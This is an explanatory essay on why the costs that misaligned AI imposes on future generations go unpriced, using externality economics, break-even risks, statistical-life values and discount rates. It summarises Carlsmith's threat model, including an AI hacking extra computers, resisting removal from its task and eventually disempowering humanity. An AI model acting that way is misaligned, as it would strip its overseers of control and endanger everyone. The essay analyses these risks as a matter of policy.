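# Why the costs of AI misalignment to future generations go unpriced, and what could be done about it

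## What an externality is and how misaligned AI could create one

An externality is a cost or benefit of an activity that falls on someone who had no part in the decision and is not reflected in the activity's price. Economists use the idea to explain why factories pollute more than people as a whole would want. Since at least 2019, some writers have applied it to companies that build artificial intelligence. They worry that a developer could release a system that humans fail to control, and that most of the harm would fall outside the company, much of it on people not yet born. If nobody charges the developer for that harm, the developer has too little reason to prevent it.

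### A mill, a fishery and four ways to charge for harm

Suppose a paper mill's waste kills $100,000 worth of fish a year in a fishery downstream, and a filter that would prevent this costs $60,000 a year. The two businesses together would gain $40,000 a year from the filter, but the mill's owner doesn't buy it because the mill would pay for it and the fishers would get the benefit. *What Are Externalities?* (Helbling, 2010), an explainer for the International Monetary Fund, treats pollution as a case of this kind, in which producers who count only their private costs produce too much of whatever harms others. Internalising the cost means making the mill bear it, so that the owner takes it into account when deciding whether to buy the filter.

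One way is bargaining. The fishers could pay the mill $80,000 a year to run the filter, which leaves each side $20,000 better off. Helbling describes a similar case, in which a landowner pays a polluter to cut emissions and recovers the money through higher rents. The economist Ronald Coase made the classic argument for such deals in 1960. If the law instead gives the fishers a right to clean water, the mill still buys the filter, because it costs less than compensating them. Either way, the parties have to find each other, agree on the facts and keep to the deal.

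In 1920, the British economist Arthur Pigou proposed that the government charge polluters a tax equal to the damage they cause, now known as a Pigouvian tax. A mill that owes $100,000 a year for unfiltered waste will buy the filter. The fishers don't have to do anything, but an official has to estimate what the fish are worth.

Liability applies after the harm, when a court orders the mill to pay for the dead fish. Under strict liability, the mill pays even if it took reasonable care. If the owner expects to pay, this should influence him or her much as the tax does, provided the fishers can prove their case and the mill has the money.

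Compulsory insurance is for firms that could not pay for all the damage they might cause. Suppose a mill keeps its waste in a tank that has a 1-in-50 chance each year of bursting and doing $5 million of damage, and that a second wall costing $60,000 a year would prevent this. The average yearly damage is $100,000. But if the mill is worth $1 million, its owner can lose only $1 million, so he faces an average yearly loss of $20,000 and skips the wall. Such a firm is judgment-proof, meaning that it could not pay the full damages, and the part it could not pay does not deter it. If the law requires the owner to insure against the full $5 million, the yearly premium will be about $100,000 without the wall and far less with it.

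Bargaining requires a victim who can negotiate, and liability requires one who can sue. Insurance also depends on such a victim, though less obviously, because insurers set prices based on the claims they expect to pay. Only the tax can work without the victim's participation, but it requires an authority that can quantify the harm. The need for a victim who can participate matters little in the case of mills, but it matters a great deal for people not yet born, who cannot bargain with anyone.

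### From unsafe products to misaligned AI

Most companies have some reason to make safe products even if they care only about profit. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written at the AI company OpenAI, traces this to three incentives: customers who pay less for dangerous goods, liability law and regulation. The first applies only to harm that customers themselves might suffer. The paper's example is a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagens for a brake fault. A driver who knew of the fault might have refused to buy the car, but a pedestrian it could hit had no part in the sale. Askell and colleagues expect companies to underinvest in preventing harm to people who aren't their customers. They also think all three incentives are weaker for AI than in other industries, partly because buyers can rarely judge how safe a complex model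 is.

AI can fail in a way that cars cannot. A misaligned AI system pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report for the funder Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2021) distinguishes misalignment from incompetence. A trading system that loses money because it misjudges a share price is pursuing the intended goal badly. A misaligned system does something its designers didn't want, and may do it well. Carlsmith compares misalignment to an employee stealing from the company, and incompetence to an employee giving a bad presentation.

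Many kinds of misalignment would cause only local harm. Carlsmith imagines a system that runs an electricity grid and, because of a flaw in its goals, cuts off one of two towns during certain storms. Misalignment is more dangerous when it leads a system to seek power, meaning that it gains and keeps resources or control against human wishes. The grid system would be seeking power if it hacked into extra computers to improve its calculations, or resisted attempts to remove it from the grid.

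Money, computing power and continued operation help with almost any goal, so an AI system that plans well and understands its situation will tend to have reasons to acquire them, whatever its goal. This claim is called instrumental convergence. Carlsmith gives a small example in which OpenAI trained teams of simulated agents to play hide-and-seek, rewarding them only for staying hidden or for finding the others. The agents learned to seize and lock the movable blocks and ramps. This is weak evidence for anything larger, since the environment was simple and nobody was trying to discourage the behaviour. Carlsmith counts instrumental convergence among the parts of his case most likely to mislead. Developers might be able to train planning systems that never consider grabbing power, even when their goals are somewhat wrong.

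His full argument has six steps, all set before 2070. Each percentage is his own estimate from 2021 and assumes the earlier steps have happened.

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power (science, business strategy, persuasion), that make and carry out plans, and that understand what power over people would get them (65%).
2. There are strong incentives to build such systems, mainly because planning is useful for so many jobs (80%).
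3. Systems that would not seek power once in use are much harder to build than systems that would, but that look attractive to deploy anyway (40%).
4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that together do more than $1 trillion of damage (65%).
5. The power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity (40%).
6. This disempowerment is an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of what humanity could have achieved (95%).

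The product is about 5%, and in May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall figure to more than 10%. He asks readers not to put much weight on these numbers. The answer ranges from roughly 1% with optimistic inputs to 40% with pessimistic ones, and he notes that most of the people he discusses the subject with are already worried about it. He also invites readers with other forecasts of AI progress to replace the first number. If the systems in step 1 are certain to arrive, the other original figures give about 8%.

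Multiplying the probabilities of Carlsmith's first four steps gives about a 13.5% chance of a trillion-dollar failure, and he thinks three in five of those failures would stop short of full disempowerment. On his 2021 numbers, then, a ruinous but survivable failure (about 8%) is more likely than a permanent one (about 5%). This matters for any remedy that relies on courts, because courts can act after a failure only if they survive it.

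Externalities enter at steps 3 and 4. A developer may knowingly deploy a doubtful system because it keeps the profit while others bear most of the risk. Carlsmith is pessimistic about correcting this, especially since the biggest costs fall on the long-term future. He compares the problem to carbon emissions, except that an AI disaster could kill the developer's own staff. But he also points out that drug companies race each other to market without a collapse in drug safety, possibly because regulation, liability and market pressure keep standards up. Institutions can therefore reduce this kind of externality, though how far they can do so for AI remains an open question.

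### Two bad endings and three groups who pay

In Carlsmith's fifth step, either everybody dies or people live on, perhaps for a very long time, with no prospect of regaining control over what happens to them. An AI system could gain that control without much violence. Carlsmith's list of routes to power includes persuasion, payment and the sale of useful goods and services.

The economics of the first ending is easier to write down. Andrew Leigh, an Australian economist and politician, did so in a 2026 lecture that the Australian Treasury published as *The economics of human extinction* (2026). He starts from a standard formula for social welfare and adds one term:

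W = E ∫ e^(−ρt) · u(c_t) · S_t dt

Here u(c_t) is the wellbeing people get from consumption at time t, and ρ is the discount rate, the yearly rate at which the weight on later wellbeing falls. E is an average over possible outcomes, and the integral adds up wellbeing from now on. The new term S_t is 1 while humanity survives and 0 from extinction onwards. A war or depression lowers c_t for some years before it recovers, whereas extinction sets everything after it in the sum to zero.

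This formula handles lasting loss of control badly. People are still alive, so S_t stays at 1, and the loss appears only if consumption falls. The formula would therefore show little loss for a comfortable population with no say over its future. Leigh accepts that a catastrophe that permanently rules out recovery belongs with extinction, and Carlsmith makes a similar judgment in assigning 95% to step 6. Carlsmith's remaining doubt is that a future run by AI systems might be good. He adds that humanity might be right to share power with such systems one day, if it chose to.

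For law, the difference is whether anyone is left to complain. Extinction leaves no claimant, no court and no insurer. After a loss of control there are injured people, and conceivably courts, though perhaps none able to enforce a judgment against whatever is in charge. For ethics, much turns on whether people who never come to exist can lose anything. On the total view, an outcome is better the more wellbeing it contains, so extinction destroys the value of all the good lives that would have followed. On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone who exists or will exist, and the never-born drop out of the account. Loss of control is harder to dismiss this way, because people go on being born into it. (Even here there is a complication: the catastrophe would also change which people are born, so it may be hard to show that any particular one of them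 would have been better off without it.)

In both endings, three groups bear the cost. The first is the developer, including its owners, managers and staff, who could lose the company and their lives. The second is living outsiders, or everyone else alive at the time. Customers mostly belong in this group, because buying a subscription gives them no real say in whether to put the whole species at risk. The third is future people, or everyone not yet born, including those who will never exist if a catastrophe happens. They could outnumber the other two groups many times over. Only the developer's share of the cost is private, and the other two shares are external.

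### How the idea developed

Economists wrote about externalities between generations long before anyone connected them with AI, and the early cases were within families. In *Intergenerational Externalities*, Lazear (1976; journal version 1983) looked at parents who underinvest in themselves because they overlook the benefits to their children. A parent's schooling may affect how well a child learns, and Lazear makes the same point about diet and infectious disease. Unlike strangers several centuries away, the children affected are few and live with the person deciding, who usually loves them.

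Kotlikoff and Rosenthal (1990), in *Some Inefficiency Implication of Generational Politics and Exchange*, moved from families to whole generations. In their model, selfish generations provide the wrong amount of durable public goods, such as dams or parks. Inefficiency can persist even when generations bargain cooperatively, because the earlier one moves first. This is discouraging for anyone hoping to rely on Coasean bargaining, even between generations that are alive at the same time.

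The philosophers Nick Bostrom, in 2013, and Toby Ord, in his 2020 book *The Precipice*, treated human survival as a public good that benefits people across generations. According to Leigh, Ord argues that reducing existential risk requires both coordination between countries and policy on behalf of later generations, each of which is hard on its own. Askell and colleagues argued that competition pushes AI developers to spend less on safety than they would otherwise choose. In 2021, Carlsmith combined the two lines of argument by contrasting the risks that a not fully altruistic developer would accept with those that society would accept, "let alone all future generations of humans".

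Leigh's lecture is the fullest account of the problem so far in economic terms. Leigh argues that a little more effort to prevent extinction would benefit society more than it would benefit whoever makes the effort, and gives five causes for this gap. Leigh argues for the direction of each cause's effect but does not estimate its size.

The first cause is the intergenerational externality. Most people with a stake in human survival have not been born yet, so they cannot vote, negotiate, buy insurance, sue, or pay the living to protect them. In Leigh's account, this cause counts only for those who give weight to future lives, as the total view does. The other causes would operate even if nobody gave future lives any weight.

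One of these is that survival is a global public good. If Australia pays for stricter safety testing, every other country gets some of the protection for free, so each government has a reason to wait for others to act. Another is what Leigh calls an innovation externality. The risk of extinction rises with the stock of dangerous capability and falls with the stock of defences, such as alignment research and monitoring. A company can sell capability, but much of the benefit from defences goes to its rivals and the public, so private money flows mainly to capability.

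The fourth cause of underinvestment is uncertainty about the risk. Insurers know from long records that a house has about a 1-in-300 chance of fire in a given year. Nobody has such records for human extinction, so official estimates may be well below the true risk, and some dangers may not have been identified. This cause explains underinvestment less well than the others do, because sparse evidence can also lead people to overestimate a risk. Leigh answers that underestimating is the worse mistake, because after extinction there is no chance to learn and try again.

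The last cause is political. Governments can earn credit for responding to a visible crisis, but preventing a catastrophe leaves no visible result. Voters have little reason to correct this, because studying a remote global danger takes effort and one vote hardly affects it. Leigh cites the outbreaks before 2020, including SARS, Ebola and Zika. Each was a warning, but many rich countries still lacked enough protective equipment or testing capacity when COVID-19 arrived.

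## How the cost of an AI catastrophe divides between developers, living people and future people

Suppose a company worth $1 trillion is deciding whether to release an AI system that would earn it $100 billion. There is some chance that humans will lose control of the system and everyone will die, in which case the company would lose its whole value. We can use these illustrative figures to compare what the developer, living outsiders and future people each stand to lose from the decision.

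The comparison uses a break-even risk, which is the probability of catastrophe at which the expected loss equals the gain, or the gain divided by the loss. For the company, $100 billion divided by $1 trillion is 10%, so if it cared only about money it would accept any risk below that. Counting its staff's lives hardly changes this. If 5,000 people work there and each life is valued at $10 million, the loss grows by $50 billion and the break-even risk falls to 9.5%.

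At $10 million per life, the deaths of all 8.2 billion living people would be a loss of $82 quadrillion. If living people received the $100 billion and bore this loss, they would break even at a risk of about 1.2 in a million. Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* estimates that Earth alone could support at least 10^16 (ten million billion) future lives. Losing that many, at $10 million each, would be a loss of $10^23, which lowers the break-even risk to 1 in a trillion. A 1-in-1,000 risk would look well worth taking to the company, but it is about 800 times the break-even risk for living people and a billion times the break-even risk once future people count equally.

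This is a little unfair to the company because it counts only the company's own gain, and AI systems also benefit their users. If users gain $1 trillion beyond what they pay, society gains $1.1 trillion from the release, and the break-even risk for living people rises to about 13 in a million. That is still thousands of times lower than the company's break-even risk of 10%.

### What the $10 million measures

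The $10 million is a value of a statistical life, which is the amount people pay for small cuts in their risk of death, scaled up to one death avoided. If 100,000 people each pay $100 for a safety device that cuts their risk of dying by 1 in 100,000, they pay $10 million in total and the devices prevent one death on average. The figure is not the price of any particular person's life. Economists estimate it from surveys and from market choices, such as how much extra pay people want for a dangerous job.

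*The value of a statistical life* (Kniesner and Viscusi, 2019) puts US estimates of this value at around $10 million. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) gives $14.2 million for 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012, because prices and real incomes have risen.

Most people are much poorer than Americans and can't pay as much for safety. In *Income Elasticities and Global Values of a Statistical Life*, Viscusi and Masterman (2017) calculated that the value of a statistical life averages $107,000 in low-income countries, $420,000 in lower-middle-income countries, $1.2 million in upper-middle-income countries and $6.4 million in high-income countries. They had to extrapolate for many countries, and in *Valuing Mortality Risk Reductions in Global Benefit-Cost Analysis*, Robinson, Hammitt and O'Keeffe (2019)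 warn that researchers know less about how much poorer populations value reductions in their risk of death.

Extrapolating the value per statistical life from rich people to poor people can go badly wrong. *The Income Elasticity of the Value per Statistical Life* (Hammitt and Robinson, 2011) reports that US agencies typically assume the value changes by 0.4% to 0.6% for each 1% change in income. At 0.5%, if the value is $10 million for an American who earns $60,000, it is $1 million for someone elsewhere who earns $600. That implies the poorer person would pay $1,000, more than a year's income, to remove a 1-in-1,000 risk of death, and the paper calls such results nonsensical.

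Using lower figures for poorer countries also raises a moral objection. The figures reflect what people can afford, and few would conclude that a death in Malawi matters less than a death in Norway. One compromise is to use a single world average of about $2 million, which is consistent with Viscusi and Masterman's figures. The break-even risk then rises from 1.2 to 6.1 in a million for living people, and from 1 to 5 in 10^12 for future people. The choice of value matters for setting a tax, but it cannot close the gap between the company and everyone else. Even if every life on Earth were valued at only $107,000, living people would break even at about 1 in 9,000, nearly 900 times below the company's threshold.

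A different objection is that a value derived from small risks cannot measure extinction. Kniesner and Viscusi describe this value as a local trade-off rate, which holds for small changes in risk. A person earning $50,000 might pay $100 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 chance of death, but could not pay $5 million to avoid a 1-in-2 chance. Likewise, humanity could never pay $82 quadrillion, which is hundreds of times what the world produces in a year.

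This objection is weaker against the break-even risk than against the total. Divided among 8.2 billion people, $100 billion is about $12 each. The break-even calculation therefore treats $12 as compensation for a 1.2-in-a-million risk of death, which is the kind of trade the measure describes. The objection is stronger at the company's 10% risk, where the same arithmetic gives $1 million a person. Most people would surely want far more than that to accept a one-in-ten chance of dying.

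A harder problem is that everyone would die together. When workers accept extra pay for a dangerous job, they expect their families and countries to carry on if they die. Extinction would end those too, so people might pay more to avoid it than to avoid an equal risk to themselves alone. Nobody can check this against wages, because no labour market offers higher pay for a small chance that everybody dies.

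The $10 million is even harder to justify for future people, because someone who never exists doesn't trade income for safety. The figure of 10^23 dollars also depends on the assumption that a life that never starts is as great a loss as a life cut short, which isn't obvious.

In January 2026 the US Environmental Protection Agency stopped putting a dollar value on the health benefits of an air-pollution rule for gas turbines, according to Mondaq's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026). The agency said dollar figures conveyed too much certainty, though it would still count the tons of pollution avoided. If officials doubt that they can price the harm from this pollution, they will have more trouble pricing human extinction.

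### How many future people there could be

Bostrom reaches 10^16 lives by assuming that Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, which gives 10^18 years of life, or 10^16 lives of a hundred years each. The assumed population is deliberately low. At today's rate of roughly 130 million births a year, 10^16 people would be born in about 77 million years.

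The larger estimates assume space travel. Bostrom estimates that the part of the universe humanity could reach would support at least 10^34 years of human life. Effective Altruism Concepts' *Number of future people* converts this to 10^32 lives but stresses that the estimate is very uncertain. If future minds run mostly on computers, Bostrom's figure rises to 10^52 lives of ordinary length. By comparison, about 100 billion people have lived so far, according to Leigh's lecture for the Australian Treasury.

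These are estimates of what is physically possible, not forecasts, and the lowest and highest differ by a factor of 10^36. But a much shorter future would still matter in the example. If humanity lasted only another thousand years at the present birth rate, 130 billion people would be born, about 16 times as many as are alive now.

### What discounting does to these numbers

A discount rate shrinks the weight of later lives. At 3%, a life that begins next year counts for 1/1.03 of a present life, a life that begins the year after for 1/1.03², and so on. If births continue forever at 130 million a year, the weights add up to

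130 million × (1/(1 + r) + 1/(1 + r)² + …) = 130 million / r

where r is the discount rate. At 3%, all future births together weigh as much as 4.3 billion present lives. At 0.1%, they weigh as much as 130 billion. Put another way, a 3% rate gives the same total as counting the next 33 years of births in full and ignoring everyone after that, while a 0.1% rate gives the same total as counting a thousand years.

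| Discount rate on lives | Weight of future births, in present lives | Break-even risk for living and future people together |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 1.9 billion | 0.99 in a million |
| 3% | 4.3 billion | 0.80 in a million |
| 2% | 6.5 billion | 0.68 in a million |
| 0.1% | 130 billion | 0.07 in a million |
| None, with 10^16 future lives | 10^16 | 0.000001 in a million |

At any discount rate between 2% and 7%, the result stays close to the 1.2 in a million for living people alone. Future people greatly affect the result only if the rate is well below 1%. They bear about a third of the total cost of extinction at a 3% rate, and nearly all of it with no discounting.

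The case against a high discount rate becomes clear over long periods. Leigh points out in the Australian Treasury lecture that at 5%, one life today outweighs 8 billion lives five centuries from now, and Christopher Columbus would outweigh everyone now alive. Even at 3%, one life today equals about 2.6 million lives in 500 years.

### Whether to discount lives at all

Economists usually derive a discount rate from a formula that goes back to the British mathematician Frank Ramsey in 1928:

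r = ρ + ηg

Here g is the growth rate of consumption, and η measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value to people as they get richer. ρ is the discount on wellbeing itself, regardless of who has it or how rich they are. The UK government uses 1.5% for ρ, 1 for η and 2% for g, which gives a discount rate of 3.5%, according to Cordes (2026), in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*.

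Only ρ clearly applies to lives, because a person's being richer is a good reason to give less weight to a dollar they receive but not to their life. If the value of a statistical life rises in step with income, it grows by 2% a year, so discounting it at 3.5% leaves a net rate of about 1.5%, which equals ρ. At that rate, future births weigh as much as 8.7 billion present lives, slightly more than the number of people now alive. Discounting a fixed $10 million per life at the full 3.5% ignores the fact that future people will probably put a higher monetary value on their safety.

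The best-known argument about ρ was over climate change. In a 2006 review for the UK government, the economist Nicholas Stern treated the choice of ρ as an ethical question. He set it above zero only because humanity might not survive to enjoy the benefits, and his value of 0.1% led to an overall rate of about 1.4%. William Nordhaus, who built one of the main economic models of climate change, replied that the overall rate should match how people save and what investments earn, and that Stern's was too low. He used 1.5% for ρ and a higher η, for an overall rate of about 5.5%. In the AI example, Stern's ρ gives future births about 15 times the weight that Nordhaus's does.

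The advantage of Nordhaus's approach is that it keeps economists from imposing their own ethics on everyone else. Its weakness over long periods is that interest rates show only how living people trade their own consumption now against their own consumption later. As a paper from the Mercatus Center at George Mason University puts it, "No one is impatiently waiting to be born." Ramsey thought it ethically indefensible to give later enjoyments less weight merely because they come later.

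A second argument for discounting future lives is that money can be invested. If it grows at 3% a year, a fund that could save one life now could save many more in a century, so a planner who gave future lives full weight would keep putting off spending it. This may be a good reason to discount when choosing between saving lives now and saving them later. It doesn't apply to extinction, which would leave no fund and nobody to save.

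The philosopher Andreas Mogensen defends a positive ρ on different grounds. Most people think they may favour their own children over strangers, and perhaps each generation may likewise give somewhat less weight to the next. This is the most plausible of the three arguments, but it supports only a modest preference for near relations. It is hard to see why kinship should keep falling by a fixed percentage every year until one living stranger outweighs millions of people in the distant future.

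Even economists who accept market discount rates may need a lower rate for the distant future. Martin Weitzman argued in 1998 that when the right rate is uncertain, one should average the weights that the possible rates give a future benefit, instead of averaging the rates. Suppose the right rate is equally likely to be 1% or 5%. A benefit 200 years away has a weight of 0.137 at 1% and almost zero at 5%, so its average weight is 0.068. This is equivalent to using a single rate of about 1.35%, and the weight is 25 times what it would be at 3%, the average of the two rates. The further away the benefit, the closer the equivalent rate gets to the lowest rate considered possible.

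The Council of Economic Advisers (2017), which advises the US president, drew on this kind of reasoning when it concluded that long-term discount rates should probably be lower. Cordes is more doubtful, because the schedule of falling rates depends heavily on which rates one assumes are possible. Weitzman's argument is also about uncertain future interest rates, and it may not be legitimate to average ethical opinions in the same way. If it is, a person who gives 90% credence to 3% and 10% to 0.1% should weigh future births at about 17 billion present lives, four times as much as at 3% alone.

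The US Office of Management and Budget (OMB) publishes Circular A-4, which sets the discount rates that agencies use to assess regulations. In the 2003 version, OMB told agencies to use both 3% and 7%. A 2023 revision replaced these with 2%, and the law firm Bergeson & Campbell noted that the rate would fall to 1.1% for effects in 2164 to 2172. In January 2025 President Trump ordered OMB to bring back the 2003 version, in an order quoted in EDGI's *Changes to EPA’s COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy*. OMB did so in February, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, so the 3% and 7% rates apply again.

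Other parts of the government use other discount rates. *Accounting Methods under EO 14192*, from OIRA, the office within OMB that reviews regulations, uses 7% to compare the costs and savings of different rules. The rate for federal water projects is 3.25% for fiscal year 2026 (Federal Register, 2026).

Cordes thinks 2% may have been too low, because central banks had held down the interest rates it was based on. He suggests 3%, with a range from 2% up to 4% or 5%. The Cato Institute criticizes researchers for often presenting an ethical choice about discounting as a scientific result. In the AI example, living people bear most of the cost at every rate from 2% to 7%, so the choice of rate matters less than whether rates designed for money should apply to the existence of people at all.

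### What the total view and person-affecting views imply

Discounting determines how much a future life counts, but some philosophers doubt that a life that never happens counts at all. Derek Parfit, a philosopher Bostrom quotes, asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people think the bigger difference is between peace and the first war. Parfit thought it was between the two wars, because only the second ends human history.

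With the example's numbers, the last 1% are 82 million people. On a person-affecting view, the second war is worse only because they die. On the total view, it is also worse because 10^16 future lives are lost. The break-even risk of extinction is therefore 1 in 10^12 on the total view, while on a person-affecting view it stays at 1.2 in a million whatever the discount rate.

Suppose instead that people survive but permanently lose control, and that this costs each person the equivalent of $1 million, a tenth of the value of a life. If 10^16 more people are born into that future, the total cost is $10^22, which on the total view makes it a tenth as bad as extinction. Bostrom likewise regards permanent failures that people survive as comparable in seriousness to extinction.

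On a person-affecting view that counts everyone who will exist, the loss of control also costs $10^22, because all of those people are born and are worse off than they should be. Extinction costs only $82 quadrillion, so on this view the loss of control is more than 100,000 times worse than everyone's death. Hardly anyone would accept that, which suggests that something is wrong with this way of counting.

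A stricter person-affecting view avoids this result. The catastrophe would also change which people are born, so it arguably makes no future people worse off if their lives are still worth living, a problem that also arises in law. Only living people then count in either ending, so loss of control costs $8.2 quadrillion, with a break-even risk of about 12 in a million, and extinction is again ten times worse. But this view also implies that a developer does not wrong future generations by leaving all of them permanently under the control of machines, so long as their lives remain barely worth living.

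The total view also has a well-known problem, which Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion. The view implies that a large enough population whose lives are barely worth living is better than ten billion people who flourish. In the example, a long future of such lives could therefore outweigh a short one in which people flourish.

Leigh favours giving future lives some weight, and he points out that people talk about being good ancestors and hope for grandchildren's grandchildren. This shows that living people care about what comes after them, though not that the never-born lose anything. On any of these views, that concern belongs in living people's own share of the cost. If they would pay extra so that humanity continues, $10 million per person understates what they would lose.

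### Whether the future would be long or good

For 10^16 people to live in the future, humanity must also survive every risk other than AI. Leigh cites Ord's estimate of a 1-in-6 chance of extinction over the coming century. If that risk continued in every later century, humanity would last about 550 more years on average, long enough for roughly 70 billion births. The break-even risk for living and future people together would then be about 1 in 8 million, which is stricter than for living people alone but far less strict than 1 in 10^12. For humanity to last a billion years on average, the average yearly risk has to fall to about one in a billion.

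Oddly, this means that the more dangerous someone thinks the world will remain, the less they should think is lost in any one catastrophe. Ord avoids this conclusion because he thinks this period is unusually dangerous and that humanity could become much safer if it gets through. He may be right, but the huge estimates of what would be lost depend on this forecast at least as much as on the ethics.

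The future could also be bad. Rozendal (2019), in *Uncertainty About the Expected Moral Value of the Long Term*, compares the total view with asymmetric views, on which adding a miserable life makes the world worse but adding a happy life doesn't make it better. On asymmetric views, extinction would prevent future misery, and the loss of future happy lives wouldn't offset that benefit. Animals also make the total harder to calculate. Leigh cites an argument that most wild animals may suffer more than they flourish. If so, human survival may matter partly because people could one day reduce that suffering.

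On the total view, uncertainty about how good the future will be has to be large to change the result much. If there's a 60% chance that the future is good and a 40% chance that it is equally bad, its expected value is a fifth of what it would be if it were certainly good. The break-even risk then rises from 1 in 10^12 to 5 in 10^12. The expected value becomes negative only if a bad future is more likely than a good one, or if bad futures are worse than good ones are good. It's very hard to know how likely either is, and a person could reasonably refuse to give a number.

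Futures that avoid catastrophe also differ a lot in value. Bostrom's "maxipok" rule of thumb is to maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* argues against this rule, on the grounds that many other ways of improving the long-term future may be comparably valuable. A developer that avoids catastrophe could still impose large costs on future people by making their world less free or less fair than it might have been. The break-even risks above don't include those costs.

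### Tiny probabilities of vast losses

In *Global Priority Setting and Existential Risk*, Beckstead lists four ethical questions that determine how urgent it is to reduce existential risk. He answers that it matters that people exist in future, that extra periods of flourishing do not add less and less value, that we should not discount the future, and that we should maximise expected value even in a one-off gamble with a low probability and enormous stakes.

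Many people find this last answer hard to accept. With the estimate of 10^52 future lives, the break-even risk for the $100 billion release would be 1 in 10^48, and nobody could show that even an ordinary household appliance is that safe. Even a 1-in-a-billion chance that the estimate is right would outweigh every other consideration, so anyone who reasons this way lets the most extreme scenario determine the decision.

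Even the 1 in 10^12 threshold is out of reach in practice. Bostrom explains that when an analysis puts a risk extremely low, the chance that the analysis is wrong may be much larger than the estimated risk. Suppose a developer's safety case has a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a serious flaw, and that with the flaw the risk of catastrophe is 1 in 1,000. The overall risk is then at least 1 in 10 million, however good the rest of the analysis is. That is below the threshold of 1.2 in a million for living people, but 100,000 times the threshold for 10^16 future lives.

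A threshold that no release could meet isn't quite a ban, because not releasing the system carries risks too. The system might have helped to stop a pandemic, or a more reckless company might release something worse. If these risks also exceed 1 in 10^12, future people have as much at stake in the decision to wait as in the decision to release. The relevant number is then the difference between the risk with the release and the risk without it, which nobody can measure at this scale.

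Those who worry about AI often reply that they aren't relying on tiny probabilities. Carlsmith, for example, estimated in 2021 that the risk from power-seeking AI was about 5%. If a single release carried one-thousandth of that risk, the chance of catastrophe would be 50 in a million. The company in the example would release the system, because its break-even risk is 2,000 times higher. Living people would refuse, even if they valued each life at $2 million and gave no weight to anyone born later.

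## Whether the harm to living people alone would justify enough caution

If living people would refuse a risky release for their own sake, a government may not have to settle what it owes to people not yet born. It could charge developers only for the harm to the living, and that charge would be large. Whether it would lead to enough caution depends mainly on what caution requires. Living people have good reason to pay for much more safety, but the answer is less clear if safety requires years of delay, during which a safe system would have saved lives.

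Gabriel Weil, a law professor who writes about AI liability, gives the example of a project with a 50% chance of earning $100 billion and a one-in-a-million chance of causing human extinction. The expected gain is $50 billion. The expected loss is 8,200 living people, or $82 billion at $10 million a life, so the bet is a bad one if only living people count. But it becomes a good bet if a life is valued at less than $6.1 million, and at the world average of about $2 million, the expected loss is only $16 billion. Counting 10^16 future lives, even at $2 million each, raises the expected loss to $20 quadrillion. At risks this low, then, counting future people can change the decision.

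### How much safety is worth buying

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue that governments should do much more to prevent catastrophes even if future generations don't matter at all. They think the usual argument from future generations is flawed because many people reject its premise and because it would have governments impose extreme sacrifices on living people for tiny reductions in risk. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis avoids both problems.

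Shulman and Thornley start with Toby Ord's estimates for the next hundred years: 10% for an existential catastrophe from AI, 3% for one from an engineered pandemic and 5% for a full-scale nuclear war. Together these make about 17%, or 1.85% per decade if the risk is constant. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people. The world's population will stay below 9 billion until 2035, so an American's chance of dying in such a catastrophe over the next decade is about 1%, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident. AI accounts for a little over half of that 1%.

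At $10 million a life, cutting that risk from 1% to 0.9% would be worth $10,000 to each American, or about $3.4 trillion in total. These figures exclude the benefit to other countries. The risk estimates are guesses, as Shulman and Thornley partly concede. They also note that the danger from AI may be more than a decade away. Even if the true risk were ten times lower, cutting it by a tenth would still be worth $340 billion.

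Stanford economist Charles Jones makes a similar case in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). He points out that the United States gave up about 4% of GDP during the COVID-19 pandemic, when the risk of death was about 0.3%. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person ($85,000).

In his model, a typical person decides how much to spend on reducing a single extinction risk that arrives after ten years. The person maximises

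u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) · β · V, where c + x = y

Here y is income, x is spending on safety and c is what remains for consumption. δ(x) is the extinction risk left after the spending, V is the value of the life that follows if humanity survives, and β discounts it for the wait. The best share of income to spend, s, satisfies

s/(1 − s) = η × δ × v

where η is the percentage fall in risk from spending 1% more, and v is the value of remaining life as a multiple of consumption.

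Jones's baseline risk is 1%. He assumes that spending could remove at most half of this risk, and that spending a year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. He sets v at 180, because $10 million is about 180 years of an average American's consumption. On these assumptions, the country should spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which would cut the risk to 0.67%. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different inputs. The recommended spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the runs and zero in a third, mostly those where the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it. These figures give no weight to future people. Adding one future population as large as today's raises the baseline recommendation from 15.8% to 29.5% of GDP.

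These percentages, from a draft of March 2025, look far too high given Jones's own inputs. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 per American and cut each person's risk of death by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million a life. The mistake seems to be in the units. The value of 180 for v is a multiple of one year's consumption, but the model compares it with ten years of spending, so v should be about 18. With that correction, optimal spending in the baseline is zero, because spending a year's GDP would cost $85,000 per person for a reduction in risk worth $25,000.

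The broader argument still holds, because the baseline implies that money would achieve very little, and it is hard to believe this of the first few billion dollars of safety work. A simpler test is how much a given sum has to achieve. Spending 1% of US GDP for one year costs about $850 per person, so it is worthwhile if it cuts everyone's risk of death by 1 in 12,000. If the risk is 1%, that means removing less than a hundredth of it. This is a modest target, though nobody knows whether safety spending would meet it.

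### What a year of delay costs

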